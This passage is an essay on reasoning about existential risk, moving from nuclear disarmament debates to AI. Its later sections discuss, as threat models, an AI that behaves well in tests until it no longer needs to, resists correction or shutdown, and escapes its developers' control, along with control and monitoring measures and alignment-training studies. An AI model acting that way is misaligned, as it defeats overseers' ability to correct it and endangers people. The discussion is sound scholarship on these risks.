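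Goodin gave two reasons for reasoning this way. The first is Schell's argument about infinite losses, which Goodin considered sound but familiar. The second applies even when the loss is finite. Sometimes we can be confident that an action would make a disaster impossible, although we cannot tell how other actions would change its probability. The philosopher Douglas Lackey objected that by this logic we should remove from our homes everything that could be used to kill someone. Goodin answered that long experience with household objects such as carving knives lets us estimate how often people use them for murder, and we have no such experience with nuclear weapons.

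He concluded that one superpower should give up its nuclear weapons and keep only defensive conventional forces, even if the other kept its nuclear weapons. He could not find a credible scenario in which a minimally rational rival would then launch an all-out nuclear attack on the disarmed country. He assumed that there were only two large arsenals and that neither government was mad or genocidal. If there were more large arsenals, he wrote, all but one of their owners would have to disarm.

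The weak point in Goodin's argument is the word "impossible". When critics pointed out that a mad leader might come to power, Goodin replied that we would have warning and could rearm in time. But if countries can rearm, all-out nuclear war has only become less likely, which is the kind of judgment about probability he wanted to avoid. His second reason survives in a weaker form. We may be more confident that a world without nuclear arsenals is safer than we are in any particular estimate of the probability of war, and that confidence can be enough to act on.

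### From "may" to "will"

Schell had another way to settle the comparison. If deterrence is bound to fail eventually, disarming is the better choice even if it is dangerous. At the start of his third essay, Schell writes that unless we get rid of the arsenals, a holocaust "not only might occur but will occur", though at the end of the first essay he had written that it might not occur at all.

Brian Martin (1983) had complained of a similar slide in Schell's account of the physical effects. He wrote in *The fate of extinction arguments* that when Schell describes a worst case as a possibility, it usually becomes "implicitly a certainty" later on. One of his examples is a 10,000-megaton attack on the United States, which would expose people to an average of 10,000 rads of radiation if the fallout spread evenly. Martin pointed out that fallout does not spread evenly, that an ordinary basement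 could cut the dose by a factor of ten or more, and that the whole Soviet arsenal came to only about 7,500 megatons.

Martin's worst case was about 500 million deaths from the attacks and perhaps several hundred million more from the collapse of farming and trade, leaving some 4 billion people alive. He wrote this in March 1983, months before the first nuclear winter results, and he now seems to have been too confident that few people would die far from the targets. But his criticism of Schell's method does not depend on those figures.

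The charge concerns Schell's estimates and does not refute the moral rule. A person can act as though something were certain without believing that it is, just as a careful hunter treats every gun as loaded. But the hunter would be wrong to believe that every gun is loaded, and Schell seems to have made the same kind of mistake about the likelihood of war.

A better argument for "will occur" than the one Schell gave is that any constant yearly risk, however small, adds up to near certainty over enough time. If the risk of nuclear war stayed at 1 per cent a year, a war would be more likely than not within 69 years and about 99 per cent likely within 460. But the risk need not stay constant. If it started at 1 per cent and fell by a twentieth each year, the chance of a war ever happening would be only about 18 per cent. These are also chances of war, which people might survive.

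Martin thought it "not unreasonable" to conclude that preventing extinction warrants extraordinary efforts, but said this does not tell us what to do. He also feared that talk of extinction would paralyse people or send them to plead with national leaders, when he thought the institutions that produce war had to be changed. Schell's own first steps were modest: a freeze on new weapons, cuts of perhaps half in the superpowers' arsenals, and arrangements to prevent accidents and misjudgments in a crisis. None of these would make extinction impossible, but they are worth doing because a smaller risk of extinction is better than a larger one.

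## The same argument about later technologies and AI

Schell's argument in *The Fate of the Earth* concerns nuclear war. The pages that set it out do not mention AI, and the book's index has no entry for computers. But he thought the limit on experiments applied to extinction by any means, and biology already made him uneasy. He wrote that a few decades earlier, physics might have seemed the dangerous branch of science and biology the beneficial one, but now that biologists were tampering with genes, "we cannot be so sure".

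He also noticed that dangers differ in how much warning they give. Global warming from burning coal also threatened the whole planet, but a nuclear war would happen too suddenly for anyone to watch the damage build up. People may still have time to learn from dangers that start small or grow slowly.

### Making errors survivable

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988, first published in 1986), the political scientists Morone and Woodhouse asked why dangerous civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, ozone depletion and global warming. They expected to find that regulators had done badly, but were fairly impressed. The book does not answer Schell directly, because it leaves out military technology, which they thought was almost surely the greater danger.

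Morone and Woodhouse wrote that trial and error works well when mistakes are bearable and people find out about them soon. Technologies that could cause a catastrophe fail the first condition and often the second. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT, for example, took about 25 years to build up. They thought experts could not calculate the risks in advance, because nobody had the necessary knowledge. They proposed first limiting how much harm a mistake could do and then learning from mistakes in the usual way.

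Their model case was recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s many people feared that an altered microbe might escape and start an epidemic. Regulators banned the riskiest experiments and required laboratories to contain the rest according to how dangerous they were. Researchers then tested some of the worst cases under controlled conditions, concentrating on the bacterium that most laboratories used. As reassuring results came in, regulators gradually relaxed the rules.

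The containment still had to work the first time, because its failure could have let a deadly microbe escape. But the method requires only the precaution to work the first time, not the technology itself, and a sealed laboratory is much easier to understand than a new organism.

Nuclear power was harder to test. Engineers could have melted down a large reactor on purpose in some remote place, but a meltdown can take many courses and one test would have shown only one of them, so they tested parts of the problem instead. In the early 1950s they let water boil inside small experimental reactors, which people had feared would make a reactor unstable. The reactors stayed stable, and the industry began to design reactors that boil water inside them.

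Even many such tests could not establish the overall risk. In 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a safety goal. For a reactor with 200 people living within a mile, the goal implied a yearly chance of no more than 1 in 10,000 that an accident would kill one of them. According to Morone and Woodhouse, an industry with a hundred reactors would need hundreds of years of experience to show that it had met the goal. For the ozone layer and the climate, they saw no realistic way to run a test at all, which is Schell's problem of the single Earth.

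### The price of forbidding trials

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who had encouraged Morone and Woodhouse in their work, worried about too much caution. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he denied that the accident had refuted his view that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued at length that taking risks makes life safer and that avoiding change has dangers of its own.

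Small trials expose unforeseen dangers while the damage is still limited. They also produce wealth and skill, which help people cope with later problems. A rule that forbids every new technology until its makers have proved it safe gives up both benefits. It would also forbid nearly everything, because nobody can prove that a new chemical is harmless at every dose.

Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, found that the historical record mostly supports Wildavsky, since technologically advanced countries have got rid of plague and famine and their people live far longer. He conceded that pessimists might say it was too early to judge nuclear weapons and genetically engineered microbes. Their objection is stronger than he suggested, because the gains in health came partly from learning from accidents that people survived. Those gains are therefore little evidence about an accident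 that nobody would survive.

Katzman also suggested that people can usefully prevent accidents in advance when a technology is familiar and cannot cause a catastrophe. When a technology is unfamiliar, prediction is difficult or impossible, so it may be better to build a general ability to recover. This advice fails for an unfamiliar technology that could kill everyone, because people could neither predict the accident well nor recover from it.

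Ten years before Wildavsky's book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, we would need to anticipate the troubles from which we could not recover. Wildavsky also accepts in the book that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He and Schell therefore seem to disagree mainly about how many technologies are like nuclear weapons. Schell's rule doesn't help answer that question, because it applies whenever extinction is possible, and an imaginative critic can find some path to extinction from almost any powerful technology.

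### From nuclear war to existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the same argument to a whole class of dangers in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to limit its potential permanently and drastically. His examples included nuclear war, engineered diseases and a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom wrote that we cannot approach such risks by trial and error because we would have no opportunity to learn from the errors. People would instead have to foresee new threats and accept the costs of preventing them.

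The reasoning is very close to Schell's, but Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers disasters with survivors. If a dictatorship took over the world and could never be overthrown, its subjects would know what had gone wrong but be unable to fix it. Schell's point that extinction leaves no witness would not apply to them, though his point about having no second chance would.

Bostrom was also willing to estimate probabilities. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He proposed maximizing the probability of avoiding one, but only as a rule of thumb, so he escapes the absurd results of treating the stake as infinite. And he was more willing than Schell to make moral compromises. He wanted countries to be prepared, as a last resort, to act pre-emptively against a state that was about to create such a risk, while Schell wanted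 a movement against extinction to follow all the ordinary rules of decent politics.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord cites Schell, along with Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit, as one of the writers of the early 1980s who saw that losing the entire future is much of what makes extinction so bad. In *Human Extinction* (2023), a history of the subject, Émile Torres distinguishes people who think extinction is bad only because of how it would happen from people who count the lost future as a further loss. Schell belongs in the second group, since he thought that a painless end to the species would still be a catastrophe.

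Ord also argues that we cannot manage existential risks by trial and error. He points out that our institutions usually deal with a danger after it has done some harm. With existential risks, we would have to act early, sometimes making large sacrifices before knowing whether the danger was real. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human goals. These are personal judgments and could be badly wrong, but they still give a government a reason to work on one danger before another.

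### The first try with a dangerous AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, apply the argument to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start from how developers make modern AI systems. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, without anyone writing out its behaviour line by line. As a result, nobody chooses the system's goals directly, and nobody yet knows how to read them reliably from the numbers.

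Training rewards an AI for behaving well in training conditions, but whatever drives produce that behaviour may lead it to behave differently when conditions change. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. A taste for sweet things led our ancestors to energy-rich food, but their descendants used their intelligence to invent sweeteners that contain no energy.

While a system is weak, its developers can catch such a mismatch and retrain the system or switch it off. At some level of ability it could resist them and, if its goals required it, kill everyone. Developers can test their methods only on systems below that level, but more capable systems will have options that no weaker system had. The methods must work on those systems on the first try, because developers cannot correct a failure afterwards.

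Good behaviour in tests may not settle the matter either. A system with other goals, if capable enough to recognize its situation, could avoid correction by behaving well until it no longer needed to. Schell did not face this problem, because the Earth does not behave differently when people study it.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch. First tries can succeed, however, as the first American attempt to land on Mars did in 1976. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that those engineers understood rockets and gravity far better than anyone understands what goes on inside an AI. That is a fair answer, but the likelihood of failure then depends on the state of the science. Having no second chance makes a failure final but does not make it probable, so the certainty in the book's title depends on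 their view that present methods are nowhere near good enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to developing more powerful AI. Schell had doubted that destroying equipment could end a danger that comes from knowledge. Even if a world council destroyed the bombs, the factories and the blueprints, he wrote, people could rebuild everything within a few decades. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect anyone to forget how to build AI, but the most powerful systems need large numbers of advanced chips, which are hard to make. They suggest a ban on keeping more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Such a halt would delay more powerful AI, though better methods could reduce the number of chips needed to build it.

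### Learning before the critical try

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had answered an earlier version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that developers must succeed on the first critical try at alignment, the task of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. He also thought there was a good chance that powerful AI systems would deliberately and irreversibly take control from humanity. But he said Yudkowsky confused the need to succeed on the critical try with an inability to learn from earlier experiments and failures. He argued that researchers can create small versions of the feared failures, study them and see which remedies work, as in other fields.

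Christiano thought the lack of a forced test made the scientific problem only somewhat harder and the institutional problem much harder. Builders whose bridge keeps collapsing have to improve the design, but a company whose AI works well enough to sell may not have to solve alignment. Experts can also disagree about which small failures matter, so the company could continue without solving it.

The history of nuclear power supports him on both points. Several years before a flaw set off the Three Mile Island accident, a similar flaw had appeared at another reactor, Davis-Besse. According to Morone and Woodhouse, the report of it apparently got lost among the thousands of reports about minor faults that the regulator received each year. Nobody acted on the evidence before the accident. Afterwards, the industry set up an institute to collect and analyse such reports. A failed critical try with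 AI would leave no opportunity to make that kind of correction afterwards.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because companies and governments take a long time to adopt new tools and reorganize around them. They argue that slow adoption gives people time to notice problems. They also deny that a more capable system automatically has more power, because people decide what it may control and can limit its access, monitor it and build in ways to stop it.

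For these reasons they make resilience their main policy. They want societies to prepare in advance to limit harm when it occurs, much as Wildavsky recommended. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few organizations, partly because such a restriction would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few systems whose failure would affect them all.

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy is good for harms that a society can outlast, such as fraud or attacks on computer networks. Whether it is enough against the risk of extinction depends on their forecast. Their claim that people adopt AI systems slowly could hold even if the systems' abilities grew rapidly. But slow adoption would be little protection if a single system could escape its developers' control and do enormous harm before most people had used it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this could happen. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the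 limits on what AI systems can reach to hold, and their argument relies on those limits as recombinant DNA research relied on the sealed laboratory.

### Whether the lessons carry over

AI differs from Schell's case in two ways. Developers can test AI systems in stages, beginning with ones too weak to do much harm, while nobody could fight larger and larger nuclear wars to find out what size would cause extinction. But AI systems also change between stages, so a result from one stage may not hold at the next.

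The first difference removes much of the difficulty Schell saw in having only one Earth to study. Developers can make thousands of copies of a system, put each in a different situation, and delete or retrain the ones that fail. They can also test how a system responds to fake opportunities to seize power. But they cannot safely test it with a real opportunity, because they have only one world in which to use it.

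The second difference resembles a problem with reactors. Morone and Woodhouse thought that what engineers learned from a flaw in one reactor would probably apply to others of the same generation. It was less likely to apply to the same maker's other generations, much less likely to apply to other makers' reactors of the same general type, and extremely unlikely to apply to other types. New AI models may differ in ability from their predecessors more than one reactor differed from the next, and the danger comes from this growth in ability.

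*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about how well alignment training carries over to new situations. It describes experiments at the AI company Anthropic on older versions of its model Claude. After researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not the results of separate audits.

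This is encouraging for Christiano, because a lesson about advising others changed how the model itself acted, and because the researchers could compare methods without harming anyone. It also shows that a good test result can mislead, since anyone who had looked only at the test would have thought the direct training worked.

Jack Lindsey (2026) gives a less hopeful picture in *Interpretability team priorities update*, also from Anthropic, where the team studies the inner workings of the company's models. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an overall judgment, while Kutasov and colleagues report particular experiments. Both can be right, since some kinds of training can carry over well even if much of it does not.

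Both sources concern whether training carries over from one situation to another. Neither tests the step that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, which is whether a method that works on a weak system will work on one strong enough to kill everyone. Poor results across situations are a reason to doubt that it will, but good results are weaker evidence in its favor, because a stronger system could fail in ways that no weaker one can.

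A long run of successes would not remove the doubt. Suppose a method worked on ten successive models and had the same chance of failing each time. By the calculation used earlier for the years since 1945, ten successes would rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Applying that limit to the eleventh model assumes that it resembles the first ten. To be more confident, developers would need to understand why the method works and keep the steps between models small enough for that explanation to remain true.
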